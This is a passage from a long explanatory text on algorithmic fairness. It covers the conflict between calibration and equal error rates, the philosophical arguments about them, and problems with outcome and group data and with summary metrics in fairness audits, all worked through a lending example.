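Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) present the proof as a graph in *On Fairness and Calibration*. The horizontal axis is the average score of a group's defaulters, and the vertical axis is one minus the average score of its repayers. These are versions of the false positive and false negative rates for scores. Every calibrated score for a group with base rate p lies on a straight line from the origin with slope (1 − p) / p, which is 0.67 for group A and 1.5 for group B. A perfect score is at the origin. The least informative calibrated score, which gives everyone in the group its base rate, is at the far end of the line. Equal error rates require the two groups to be at the same point, but their lines have different slopes and meet only at the origin.

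*Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) derives the conflict between equalised odds and calibration from the gap in approval rates. If a lender approves each applicant with a probability equal to their calibrated score, each group's approval rate equals its base rate, so the rates differ by 20 points. Equalised odds would shrink that gap to the 12 points found in the previous section. McNamara shows that any rule that shrinks the gap by any amount cannot be calibrated.

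### Keeping calibration and one error rate

Equal opportunity constrains only one error rate, so a lender can combine it with equal precision. It could approve 360 repayers and 90 defaulters in group A and leave group B's approvals unchanged. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 60% and a precision of 80%. But cutting group A's approvals this way still helps nobody in group B, and the lender would make 10 more bad loans.

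Pleiss and colleagues show that something similar happens with calibrated scores. They assume the lender already has the best score it can get for each group, so it can equalise an error rate only by making the score worse for the group it predicts better. Their method picks people at random from that group and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. This keeps the score calibrated, because a random sample of the group repays at the base rate.

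Suppose repayers have an average score of 0.8 in group A and 0.7 in group B. To equalise these averages, the lender tosses a coin for each of group A's 1,000 applicants and gives about half of them a score of 0.6, whatever their payment history. If it lends only to people who score above 0.7, it refuses everyone in that half. The change also raises the average score of group A's defaulters from 0.30 to 0.45, while group B's stays at 0.20, so equalising one error rate widens the gap in the other.

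The method also has a limit, because a calibrated score cannot give group A's repayers an average below 0.6, the average they get when the lender discards everything it knows about them. If group B's repayers averaged 0.55, no calibrated score could make the two groups' averages equal.

Pleiss and colleagues proved that, under their assumption, no other calibrated method of equalising the error rate produces fewer errors. A different method might spread the harm more evenly within the group but could not reduce it. They also proved that a lender that tries to equalise two different combinations of the error rates again needs perfect prediction.

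They tried the method on three datasets. On census income data, they equalised false negative rates between men and women, but the gap in false positive rates grew. On heart disease data, they equalised a weighted cost that counted a missed diagnosis as three times as bad as a false alarm. Middle-aged and older patients already had similar costs, so little had to change. The method failed on COMPAS because matching the false positive rate of black defendants would have required a score for white defendants that was worse than giving each of them the base rate.

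Pleiss and colleagues advise practitioners in many settings to choose between calibration and equal error rates instead of pursuing a weakened version of both. For COMPAS, they thought the most meaningful improvement would be to predict better for black defendants, using more data or more relevant features. That would reduce errors without making anyone's score worse, but only if such data exist.

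### Separate requirements for scores and decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) point out in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that the impossibility theorems require calibration and equal error rates of the same output. They propose calibrating the score and equalising error rates only for the decisions based on it.

Imagine that a credit bureau has detailed data and the lender sees only the bureau's score. The lender breaks even at 0.7 and approves everyone above it. If the bureau's data are good enough to sort group B with error rates of 0.8 and 0.2, it can issue just two scores in each group:

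| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 0.857 | 0.727 |
| Lower score | 0.273 | 0.143 |

In each group, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters get the higher score. The scores are calibrated because each equals the repayment rate of the people who receive it. In both groups the higher score is above 0.7 and the lower score is below it, so a single threshold of 0.7 yields equalised odds. The theorem still holds, since repayers' average score is 0.74 in group A and 0.61 in group B, but the lender's decisions do not reflect that difference.

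This works only if precision in each group is at least as high as the lender's threshold and the repayment rate among refused applicants is below it. If a default cost the lender $900 instead of $700, its threshold would be 0.75. It would then refuse everyone in group B with a score of 0.727, and no calibrated score could lead it to make the decisions in the example. Reich and Vijaykumar show that more informative data make the conditions easier to meet, which is an argument against dropping features for the sake of fairness. They report that their method eliminated the error gaps in COMPAS while preserving calibration. Pleiss and colleagues, who had found this impossible, were trying to equalise average scores rather than the error rates of decisions. When applied to lending, Reich and Vijaykumar's method gave higher profits and more loans to creditworthy applicants than leaving out sensitive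 features did.

Precision still differs between the groups, as Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge, so anyone who shares Northpointe's view of fairness would object. The solution also depends on the lender knowing less than the bureau. Suppose the bureau reaches the new error rates by adding 70 people to the 150 whom the lender already approves in group B. Of the people added, 40 repay and 30 default, a repayment rate of 57%. The lender would refuse these 70 if it could distinguish them from the original 150, who are more likely to repay. It approves them only because all 220 have the same score.

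### Changing the stakes

The theorems take base rates as given, but people may change their behaviour in response to how an institution judges them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, ask whether an institution could use this response to make the base rates equal.

Suppose taxpayers decide whether to comply with the law, knowing that the tax office will later use imperfect evidence to choose whom to audit. Avoiding an audit is worth r to each taxpayer. A compliant taxpayer avoids one with probability TPR, and a non-compliant taxpayer with probability FPR. Complying is therefore worthwhile if it costs no more than r × (TPR − FPR).

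The tax office can first equalise the error rates, which makes TPR − FPR the same in both groups. If one group still complies less because compliance costs its members more, the office can raise the stakes r for that group until the compliance rates match. The base rates are then equal, so equal error rates no longer conflict with equal precision. Penn and Patty prove that, in their model, some combination of error rates and stakes always achieves this without discouraging compliance in either group.

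The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. Suppose compliance costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and average 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. If TPR − FPR is 0.6, avoiding an audit must be worth 1.67 more to people in group Y than to people in group X. No common value of r will work when costs are higher for group Y throughout the distribution, as they are here. If the two distributions cross, a common value may exist, but if they cross only at a negative cost, it works by discouraging compliance.

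Institutions sometimes accept unequal stakes. Penn and Patty's examples are means-tested benefits and fines scaled to income. But these depend on income, and fining someone more for the same offence because of their race would be much harder to defend. The method also cannot help when incentives cannot change the outcome, as with a medical diagnosis or a past crime. Loan repayment depends partly on incentives, because some borrowers choose to default and others default because they lose their jobs.

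### Whether fairness requires equal error rates

None of these methods lets a lender satisfy every measure at once, so someone has to decide which measure matters more. The earlier objection that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves would, if correct, remove this dilemma. The philosopher Robert Long argues for it in *Fairness in machine learning* in several steps, some stronger than others.

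A threshold, such as the lender's 0.7, reflects how a decision maker weighs one kind of mistake against the other. If a given mistake is equally bad for members of either group, a fair decision maker gives it the same weight in both groups and so uses the same threshold for everyone.

Calibration matters for the same reason. Suppose a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but a 60% chance for black defendants. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 8 would in effect apply a lower risk threshold to black defendants, perhaps without knowing it.

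One reply is that mistakes are often not equally bad. Detention before trial may do more damage to black defendants and their communities, and Long accepts that this could justify a higher threshold for detaining them. But that justification rests on the damage, so it would apply whatever the base rates were, and the right thresholds would not necessarily equalise the error rates.

Equal false positive rates require different thresholds for different groups. According to Long, a calibrated score with one threshold always produces a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. To show that this needn't involve racial proxies or prejudice, Long imagines using stride length to predict who is over six feet tall and should stay out of a cave. Stride length predicts height equally well for men and women, but it wrongly excludes a larger share of men under six feet than of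 women under six feet.

The group with the higher base rate doesn't always have the higher false positive rate. Suppose a lender could predict repayment perfectly in group A but knew nothing about individuals in group B, and so gave all of them a score of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, the false positive rate would be 0% in group A and 100% in group B, even if group A had the higher base rate. Error rates depend on how well the score predicts repayment in each group as well as on base rates. A lender can therefore narrow a gap by getting better data on the group it predicts badly, without changing any thresholds.

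The final step is that the gap gives nobody grounds for complaint. Long describes a teacher who gives every paper an A or a B and is right about 80% of the Bs in each of two discussion sections:

| | Papers that deserve an A | Of these, wrongly given a B |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Section 2 | 10 | 4 (40%) |

Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A but got a B, complains that the grading was unfair to section 2. Long thinks Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to the section, since the same teacher applied the same rubric to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, which depend on how others fared, from non-comparative ones. In these terms, Long accepts that Filbert has a non-comparative complaint but denies that he has a comparative one.

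If the teacher's chance of making a mistake depended only on the grade a paper deserved, A papers in the example would fare equally well in both sections. They fare four times worse in section 2, so the A papers there must differ in some other way. Perhaps more of them are borderline, in which case Filbert was unlucky. Or perhaps students in section 2 learned to write in a style that the rubric undervalues, and then Filbert has a fair point about the rubric. The table would be the same in both cases, so Long is right that the gap alone does not prove unfairness, but it is a good reason to look at the rubric.

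The philosopher Brian Hedden has a cleaner example, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes in its summary of a reply to him. Everyone holds a coin, and the task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The coins have different biases, and the predictor knows each one exactly. A version with simple numbers has two rooms of twenty people. In the first room, ten coins have a 90% chance of heads and ten have a 10% chance. In the second, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. The best possible rule is to predict heads whenever the chance is above 50%. On average ten coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal, but the rule's expected error rates are not:

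| | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| First room | 90% | 10% |
| Second room | 60% | 40% |

The rule predicts as accurately as possible and ignores which room people are in. Hedden concludes that equal error rates can't be necessary for fairness, and that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that the example doesn't rule out.

This is convincing as a claim about every possible predictor. The reply that the institute summarises accepts this, but argues that the claim does not carry over to most of the automated systems in use, and that the criteria might even be necessary for some of them. One important difference is that a lender's score contains only what the lender chose to collect, whereas a coin's bias is all there is to know about the coin. If group B is like the second room because the lender never asked for records of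 rent payments, which many of its members could have supplied, the members who repay can reasonably object that the lender could have recognised them and did not.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel object on statistical grounds that error rates depend on the whole distribution of risk in a group, not only on the threshold. Suppose 300 more people from group B, who have no prospect of repaying, apply and are refused. Group B's false positive rate falls from 10% to 5%, although the lender has treated nobody else differently. Likewise, 400 new applicants in group A who are certain to repay would raise its true positive rate from 80% to 88%. A lender could improve its figures by advertising to the right people, and an auditor could mistake a change in who applies for a change in policy.

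In the abstract of a talk posted under the title *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*, Goel argues that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is supposed to protect. He often prefers to treat people of similar risk similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. But he also says that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable", as the lending example shows. If the lender ignored everything about group B's applicants and gave them all a score of 0.4, the score would be calibrated within groups. With a threshold of 0.7 for everyone, the lender would refuse all 200 of group B's repayers.

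That lender passes the tests of calibration and a uniform threshold. Long can still criticise it, because he says a procedure may be unfair if it is less accurate than it needs to be. The obvious sign of a problem would be a true positive rate of 80% in group A and 0% in group B. Precision couldn't be calculated for group B, since the lender approves nobody there. So even on Long's view, error rates can be useful evidence of unfairness, although they don't define it.

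The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends equal error rates by distinguishing what a decision maker should believe from what it should do. Precision concerns belief because it measures how far to trust a prediction, while error rates concern how a policy treats people because they show how its mistakes fall on those with and without the predicted trait. Hellman thinks that fairness is mainly about treatment, and that a gap in error rates suggests unfairness without establishing it.

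Chouldechova shows how a gap in false positive rates can lead to unequal sentences. Suppose a high score adds a fixed amount to a defendant's sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentences between the races is that amount multiplied by the difference in false positive rates, even if the score is equally precise for both races. In ProPublica's figures the rates differ by 21 percentage points, so if a medium or high score added a year, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about eleven weeks longer on average than their white counterparts.

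The calculation assumes that judges follow the score, but they may not. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best "a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". That applies to calibration as much as to error rates. To find out whether black defendants spend longer in jail, an investigator has to look at what judges do with the scores.

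Some philosophers also doubt that calibration is essential. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* observes that people don't normally consider a hiring process biased merely because it is not calibrated across groups, and sees no reason to hold algorithms to a different standard. If so, adjusting a score to reduce a gap in false positive rates is not automatically unfair. Long would answer that people with the same chance of repaying then face different thresholds, and somebody just below the higher one has a complaint too. Hiring and algorithms may also differ less than they seem to, since employers rarely state a probability that anyone could check.

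Hoda Heidari and colleagues help locate the disagreement by matching statistical criteria to philosophical theories of equality of opportunity. In John Rawls's theory, people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their background. If the true outcome stands for talent and effort, this becomes equalised odds. They show that luck egalitarianism, which objects to inequalities that people did not bring on themselves, leads to equal predictive values under a different set of assumptions. The choice between the criteria then depends partly on what the outcome measures. If repayment shows how responsibly someone handles money, repayers in group B have a strong claim to the same chance of a loan as repayers in group A. If it mostly shows who had savings when they lost a job, the claim is weaker, because the people who defaulted may have been just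 as responsible.

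## The outcome and group data a test needs

A lender that wants to compare error rates has a reliable record of its own decisions, but often lacks reliable data on applicants' outcomes and groups. Its outcome data may measure the wrong thing, contain mistakes or leave most people out, and it may not know anyone's group. The lending example has so far assumed that both kinds of data are complete and correct.

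### Choosing the outcome

American health systems use algorithms to pick patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm, using data on 43,539 white and 6,079 black patients at a large hospital. The hospital automatically selected anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

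The gap arose because the algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs, not illness. Those costs were about $1,800 a year lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost for both races.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration, but an error-rate test that used high cost as the true outcome would have missed the same problem. If a very sick patient received little care and was left out, the test would have counted that as a true negative, and so as a correct decision.

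They then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients' share of the highest-risk 3% was 14.1% when the algorithm predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Each algorithm also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, so accuracy was little help in choosing among them.

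The study also simulated swapping healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker black patients below it until the two were equally ill, which raised the black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, mistakenly attribute this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. Changing the outcome did help, though. When the manufacturer tried an index that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among black patients over white patients with the same score fell by 84%.

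Criminal justice has a similar problem: courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record who is arrested or charged. ProPublica's figures for COMPAS count new charges, so a "false positive" may be someone who did reoffend but wasn't caught. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, call this systematic error "label bias" and show that it can make using extra data harmful.

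Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since fewer offences lead to the same number of arrests there. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime, an algorithm that uses it as a feature will predict future arrests better but future crimes worse. Adding features, suggested in the previous section as a way to narrow gaps in error rates, is therefore safe only if the algorithm is trained to predict the right outcome.

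Even a perfectly recorded outcome can reflect discrimination. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that if employers are less likely to hire disabled people, disabled borrowers will find it harder to repay. Equal opportunity doesn't correct for this.

### Mistakes in the recorded outcome

Suppose the lender has chosen the right outcome but some of its records are wrong. Let q be the share of recorded repayers in a group who really repaid. If the mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions among people with the same true outcome, then

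recorded TPR = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR.

Two groups with the same true error rates will therefore have different recorded true positive rates if q differs between them, unless the lender's decisions are unrelated to repayment. If the recorded rates are equal even though q differs, the true rates are generally unequal.

Recording mistakes can make q, the share of recorded repayers who actually repaid, differ between groups even when the mistakes are equally common in both. Suppose a lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group, and its records wrongly show 10% of each group's defaulters as having repaid. If group B has a larger share of defaulters, q might be 94% in group A and 87% in group B. The recorded true positive rates would then be 76% and 72%.

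Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give an example in which only one group's records are wrong. In lending terms, group A has 200 repayers, all recorded correctly. Group B has 300 repayers, but a quarter of the group's records are wrong, some in each direction. A classifier trained to have equal true positive rates on these records does this:

| | Group A | Group B |
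|---|---|---|
| Recorded repayers approved | 100 of 200 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| True repayers approved | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 300 (67%) |

A perfect classifier would fail the test on the same records. It would approve all of group A's recorded repayers but only 75% of group B's, because the other 25% (75 people) actually defaulted. A perfect classifier is guaranteed to pass only when the test uses true outcomes, so enforcing equality on bad records can lead a lender to reject a perfect rule in favour of a poor one.

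The effect of recording errors depends on their direction. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) shows that equal true positive rates still hold when some repayers in the disadvantaged group are randomly recorded as defaulters, but equal false positive rates do not.

Suppose the lender again approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, but its records wrongly list a quarter of group B's 200 repayers as defaulters. The 150 repayers recorded correctly are a random sample of the 200, so the lender has approved 80% of them. The other 50, of whom it approved 40, are counted as defaulters. In the records, the lender has approved 100 of group B's 350 defaulters, or 29%. Trying to close this false gap between the groups could lead it to refuse more people in group B.

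If instead the records show some of group A's defaulters as repayers, the mistake distorts the group's measured true positive rate but not its false positive rate. Neither kind of mistake affects demographic parity, because it doesn't use outcomes.

Even when a lender can still meet a fairness criterion despite errors in its data, those errors can leave people worse off. A lender whose records miss repayers in group B will underestimate how many of that group are good risks and set their threshold too high. If it also enforces equal opportunity, it will raise group A's threshold to match. Liao and Naghizadeh simulated such mistakes in the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. Without a fairness constraint, even fairly low rates of these mistakes led the lender to exclude all black applicants. Every constraint that Liao and Naghizadeh tried prevented this.

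An analyst who knows how often the mistakes occur can correct for them. In the example, if the analyst knows that the records miss a quarter of group B's repayers, they can work out that 50 of the recorded defaulters repaid and that the lender approved 40 of those. Removing the 50 leaves 60 approvals among 300 defaulters, the true rate of 20%. Wang, Liu and Levy build this kind of correction into training, using noise rates for each group that are either known or estimated from the data. The corrected rates are only as accurate as those estimates, and a lender usually has no verified outcomes to check the estimates against.

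### Outcomes for refused applicants

Repayment is a "selective label", the term researchers use for an outcome that appears only after one of the possible decisions, here approval. The lender in the example can see only this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 480 | 120 |
| Approved and defaulted | 80 | 30 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 440 | 350 |

The true positive rate depends on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. If they would all have defaulted, the rate would be 100% in both groups. If they would all have repaid, it would be 52% in group A and 26% in group B. The lender therefore can't tell from its own records which group has the higher rate. But it can calculate precision in each group, because precision depends only on approved borrowers, so it can check Northpointe's measure of fairness much more easily than ProPublica's.

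A lender can't measure the equal opportunity gap using only approved borrowers. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap calculated this way is always zero. Every repayer in that data was approved, so the approval rate among repayers is 100% in every group, under any policy.

One remedy is to train a model on approved borrowers and use it to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. This assumes that applicants with the same recorded features repay at the same rate whether or not the lender approves them. The assumption fails if loan officers turned people down for good reasons they didn't record. The model must also be accurate for the refused applicants, who may differ a lot from the borrowers it was trained on.

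In the example, 120 of the people refused in group A and 80 in group B would have repaid. If the model gets group A right but predicts only 30 repayers in group B, the estimated true positive rate in group B is 120 out of 150, or 80%. The real gap of 20 points has vanished because the model was too pessimistic about the people the lender refused. Valdrighi and colleagues give the general relationship as

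estimated TPR = true TPR × (1 − rε / φ),

where r is the share of the group refused, ε is how far the model overestimates their repayment rate (negative if it underestimates), and φ is the group's base rate after filling in the guesses. They warn that an algorithm told to minimise the estimated gap may exploit such errors without reducing the real gap.

An analyst can estimate the model's error among refused applicants by testing it on approved borrowers and giving more weight to those who resemble the people the lender refused. This reweighting works only if every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. A lender that has always refused everyone below a fixed score has no borrowers from that range to reweight. If a lender approved only a few applicants in that range, the estimate depends heavily on them.

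The lender can fix that by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. This method needs the fewest assumptions. If the lender approved one in ten of the people it now refuses, it would expect 20 more repaid loans and 59 more defaults. With $300 earned on each repaid loan and $700 lost on each default, the experiment would cost about $35,000, a third of the lender's $103,000 profit. The lender would learn the outcomes of only 35 people in group B, so the estimate would have a large sampling error.

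Valdrighi and colleagues combine the three remedies in an algorithm that fills in missing outcomes, uses reweighting to limit how wrong the guesses can be, and approves some extra people to improve them. In partly simulated settings, it came close to the fairness and profit of an algorithm given every outcome. The simulations were necessary because real data would not have included every outcome, but they guaranteed that decisions depended only on recorded features, whereas a real lender's past decisions may also have depended on unrecorded ones.

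### Decisions that change the outcome

Sometimes the outcome is recorded for everyone, but the decision has changed it. If a school tutors struggling students and later tests a risk score against exam results, students who passed because of the tutoring will count as never having been at risk.

Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, use this example to argue for a different version of equalised odds. They replace the observed outcome Y with Y⁰, the outcome that would occur without the intervention. Counterfactual equalised odds requires the prediction to be independent of group among people with the same Y⁰. (The counterfactual concerns the decision, not what would happen if someone belonged to a different race.)

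In their simulation, 60% of minority students who need a tutor already have one, compared with 40% of majority students who need one. The school adopts a score that satisfies ordinary equalised odds, flagging 80% of students who fail and 10% of students who pass in each group. Suppose tutoring always works. Among students who need a tutor, those who had one pass and those who did not fail, so the score flags these shares:

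- Minority: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 80% = 38%
- Majority: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 80% = 52%

If the school now gives tutors only to the students the score flags, the share of minority students in need who get a tutor falls from 60% to 38%, while the majority's share rises from 40% to 52%. The score passes the ordinary test and makes minority students worse off because they were getting more help before. The harm is smaller when tutoring is less effective, but in the simulation minority students are still worse off whenever tutoring works for more than about half of those who need it.

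Y⁰ is unknown for anyone who received the intervention, so estimating it is difficult for the same reason as with selective labels. Mishler and colleagues use causal inference methods, which need data on whatever influenced both the decision and the outcome. If teachers gave tutors to students they knew were having trouble at home, and the data don't record that trouble, the estimates will be wrong. Y⁰ is also unknown for defendants detained before trial, because they have little chance to reoffend in jail and the relevant outcome is what they would have done if released.

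### Missing or guessed groups

Many organisations don't know which group people belong to, because the law restricts collecting this information or people decline to give it. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, report that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta. Organisations commonly guess people's groups from other data instead. According to Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Meta has predicted race from ZIP codes and census data to measure racial fairness, and Twitter has used a similar approach.

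Wrong guesses about group membership mix the groups together, which usually makes them look more alike. Suppose that 10% of the repayers the lender places in group A belong to group B, and 30% of those it places in group B belong to group A. If these mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan, the measured gap is 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6 times the true gap, so the lender's 20-point gap looks like 12. On the COMPAS data, Zhu and colleagues guessed race from surnames and found models with a measured disparity of 0.02 when the true figure was above 0.10. The guesses also made one type of model look fairer than another when the reverse was true.

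Guessing people's group can exaggerate a gap if the mistakes are related to the decisions. Suppose a lender guesses group from addresses. It correctly identifies the two-thirds of group B's repayers who live in neighbourhoods where most people belong to group B, and mistakes the rest for members of group A. It approves 50% of the repayers it identifies correctly and 80% of those it mistakes for group A, so group B's true approval rate is 60%. If group A's rate is 80%, the true gap is 20 points, but the lender measures 50% for group B and a gap of 30 points.

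Analysts can also use probabilities, counting someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group B as 0.7 of a person in that group. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) does this on encrypted data, but its "false positive rate" divides false positives by everyone in the group, not just by those with a negative outcome. In the lending example, this would give 8% for group A and 6% for group B, while the usual definition gives 20% and 10%.

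If no dataset contains both group and outcome for the same people, an analyst generally can't calculate the gap in error rates between groups without strong assumptions. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, calculate how large the gap could be. They need one dataset with features and group, to train a model that predicts group from features and to measure its errors, and another with features and outcomes.

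If the guesser puts only 30 of the lender's 1,500 applicants in the wrong group, 15 in each, and the measured true positive rates are 80% for group A and 60% for group B, the real gap could still be much larger or smaller than 20 percentage points. In the worst case, all 30 are repayers, the lender refused the 15 wrongly placed in group A, and it approved the 15 wrongly placed in group B. Moving them to their real groups changes the rates to 82.5% and 52.5%. If the lender instead approved the first 15 and refused the second, the corrected rates are 77.5% and 67.5%. Even with a guesser that is 98% accurate, the lender can therefore tell only that the gap is between 10 and 30 points, because 15 people are a large share of group B's 200 repayers.

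Zhu and colleagues show how to get a single estimate of the gap between groups from three predictors of group membership, none of which has to be very accurate. The analyst can work out each predictor's error rate from how often the three agree, then use those rates to correct the measured gap. Using weak predictors also protects people's privacy. But the method assumes that the predictors make errors independently, and predictors based on surname and address might both be wrong about the same person, such as someone who married into another group.

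### Adjusting decisions with imperfect group data

A lender may want to reduce a gap even if it can't measure it exactly. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied what happens when a lender uses faulty group data to work out how to adjust a finished classifier's decisions. They proved that the adjustment never widens the true gap in either error rate if two conditions hold:

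- Among people with the same true outcome and group, mistakes about group are unrelated to the classifier's original predictions.
- For each true outcome, the share of group A recorded as B and the share of group B recorded as A add up to no more than 100%, and neither is 100%.

If the shares add up to less than 100%, the adjustment always narrows any gap. Random mistakes make the classifier look fairer than it is, so the lender corrects it in the right direction but by too little. If the shares add up to more than 100%, the records give the wrong group more often than random guesses would, and the correction can go in the wrong direction.

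The first condition is harder to satisfy. It is plausible if the lender guesses race from surnames and scores applicants on income, but not if it uses addresses for both. Awasthi and colleagues found that even a moderate violation can leave a larger gap than before. Their result also assumes that the lender knows each new applicant's true group when it decides. It therefore suits an employer whose old records are unreliable but whose applicants now state their sex, but not a lender that can only guess.

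A lender that never sees the true group might try to equalise error rates between the guessed groups. Bharti and colleagues show that this minimises the worst-case gap between the true groups only if the guesser makes as many mistakes in one direction as in the other. Otherwise, the classifier with the smallest worst-case gap has somewhat different error rates for the two guessed groups.

### Questions to settle first

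Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to name who chose a system's objective, what alternatives they considered, and why any proxy is a reasonable stand-in. For an error-rate test, the questions to settle before calculating anything are, in order:

1. What is the decision for, and does the recorded outcome measure that or only something easier to record?
2. Who recorded the outcome, and could they have made more mistakes, or different ones, in one group?
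3. Whose outcomes are missing, and what evidence is there about how those people would have done?
4. Could the decision have changed the outcome?
5. Did people state their own group or did someone guess it, and how often are the guesses wrong among people with each outcome?
6. Do the guesses use any of the same information as the classifier?

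## Measuring the gap between groups

An auditor with good records of outcomes and groups still has to estimate the gap from them. The estimate depends on how the auditor summarises the counts and on how many people the records cover.

### From records to rates

Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, write out the usual estimator for equal opportunity. For the lender, with a further step for equalised odds, it works like this:

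1. Take a random sample of applicants whose outcomes and groups are on record, leaving out anyone whose data helped to train the classifier.
2. Fix the threshold, then run the classifier on everyone in the sample.
3. Calculate each group's true positive rate, which is 480/600 = 0.8 in group A and 120/200 = 0.6 in group B.
4. Subtract one rate from the other, which gives a true positive gap of 0.2.
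5. Do the same for defaulters. Here 80/400 − 30/300 gives a false positive gap of 0.1.

The test data must exclude people from the training data because a flexible classifier can memorise them. A classifier that had memorised every past borrower would make no mistakes about them in either group, so the measured gap would be zero even if the classifier made many mistakes about new applicants from group B. Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results causes a milder version of the same problem.

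### Combining two gaps into one number

Equalised odds involves two gaps, which software often combines into one number. By default, Fairlearn reports the larger gap, which is 0.2 for the lender, but it can report the mean, 0.15, instead. Adding the gaps would give 0.3.

IBM's AIF360 toolkit averages the gaps in two ways. Its "average odds error" ignores the direction of each gap and gives 0.15. Its "average odds difference" subtracts the privileged group's rates from the other group's and keeps the signs, so it gives −0.15 if group A is privileged.

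Because the average odds difference keeps the signs of the gaps, opposite gaps can cancel. Suppose the lender approved 40% of group B's defaulters instead of 10%. Group B's true positive rate would be 20 points below group A's and its false positive rate 20 points above, so the average odds difference would be zero. Opposite gaps like these arise when a lender is worse at telling good risks from bad ones in group B. AIF360's documentation is therefore wrong that a value of 0 indicates equality of odds, although this is true of the average odds error.

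Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the documentation for another software library, defines "average odds" with the sign of the true positive gap reversed. With that definition, the true and false positive gaps cancel when one group has higher rates of both, as group A does here.

| Summary | Lender's actual decisions | If it approved 40% of group B's defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| Larger gap | 0.20 | 0.20 |
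| Mean gap, ignoring signs | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Sum of the gaps | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Signed mean, B minus A | −0.15 | 0 |
| Signed mean with the true positive gap reversed | −0.05 | −0.20 |

If a regulator required a figure within 0.1 of zero, the lender would fail on AIF360's signed mean and pass on Fidelity's. Publishing each group's two rates avoids this problem and lets anyone calculate the summary they prefer. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports a similar finding by the company Fime and academic partners, that no single metric could reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition.

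### Differences, ratios and tolerances

An auditor can also divide the lower rate by the higher one. For the lender, this gives 0.75 for true positive rates and 0.5 for false positive rates. Fairlearn's ratio measure reports the smaller of the two by default. The lender's true positive gap therefore looks worse than its false positive gap when measured as a difference, but better when measured as a ratio.

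The ratio also depends on whether the auditor compares approval rates or refusal rates. The lender approves 60% of group B's repayers and 80% of group A's, so dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.75. It refuses 40% of group B's repayers and 20% of group A's, which gives 0.5. The difference is 20 percentage points in both cases.

Ratios are most useful for rare errors. If a classifier falsely accuses 0.1% of innocent people in one group and 1% in another, the difference is less than one percentage point, but those in the second group face ten times the risk. However, ratios of small rates are unstable, because a single extra error can double them.

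Auditors often call a gap acceptable if it is below some tolerance, such as 0.1 or 0.05. These numbers are conventions and don't follow from the definition of equalised odds. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests basing the tolerance on the gap that existed before the model was used, such as the gap under a hospital's current standard of care. This gives the tolerance a meaning, though the old system may also have been unfair.

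### Sampling error

The lender's 1,500 applicants are a sample of the people it might have dealt with, so another 1,500 would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from sample to sample. For the true positive gap it is

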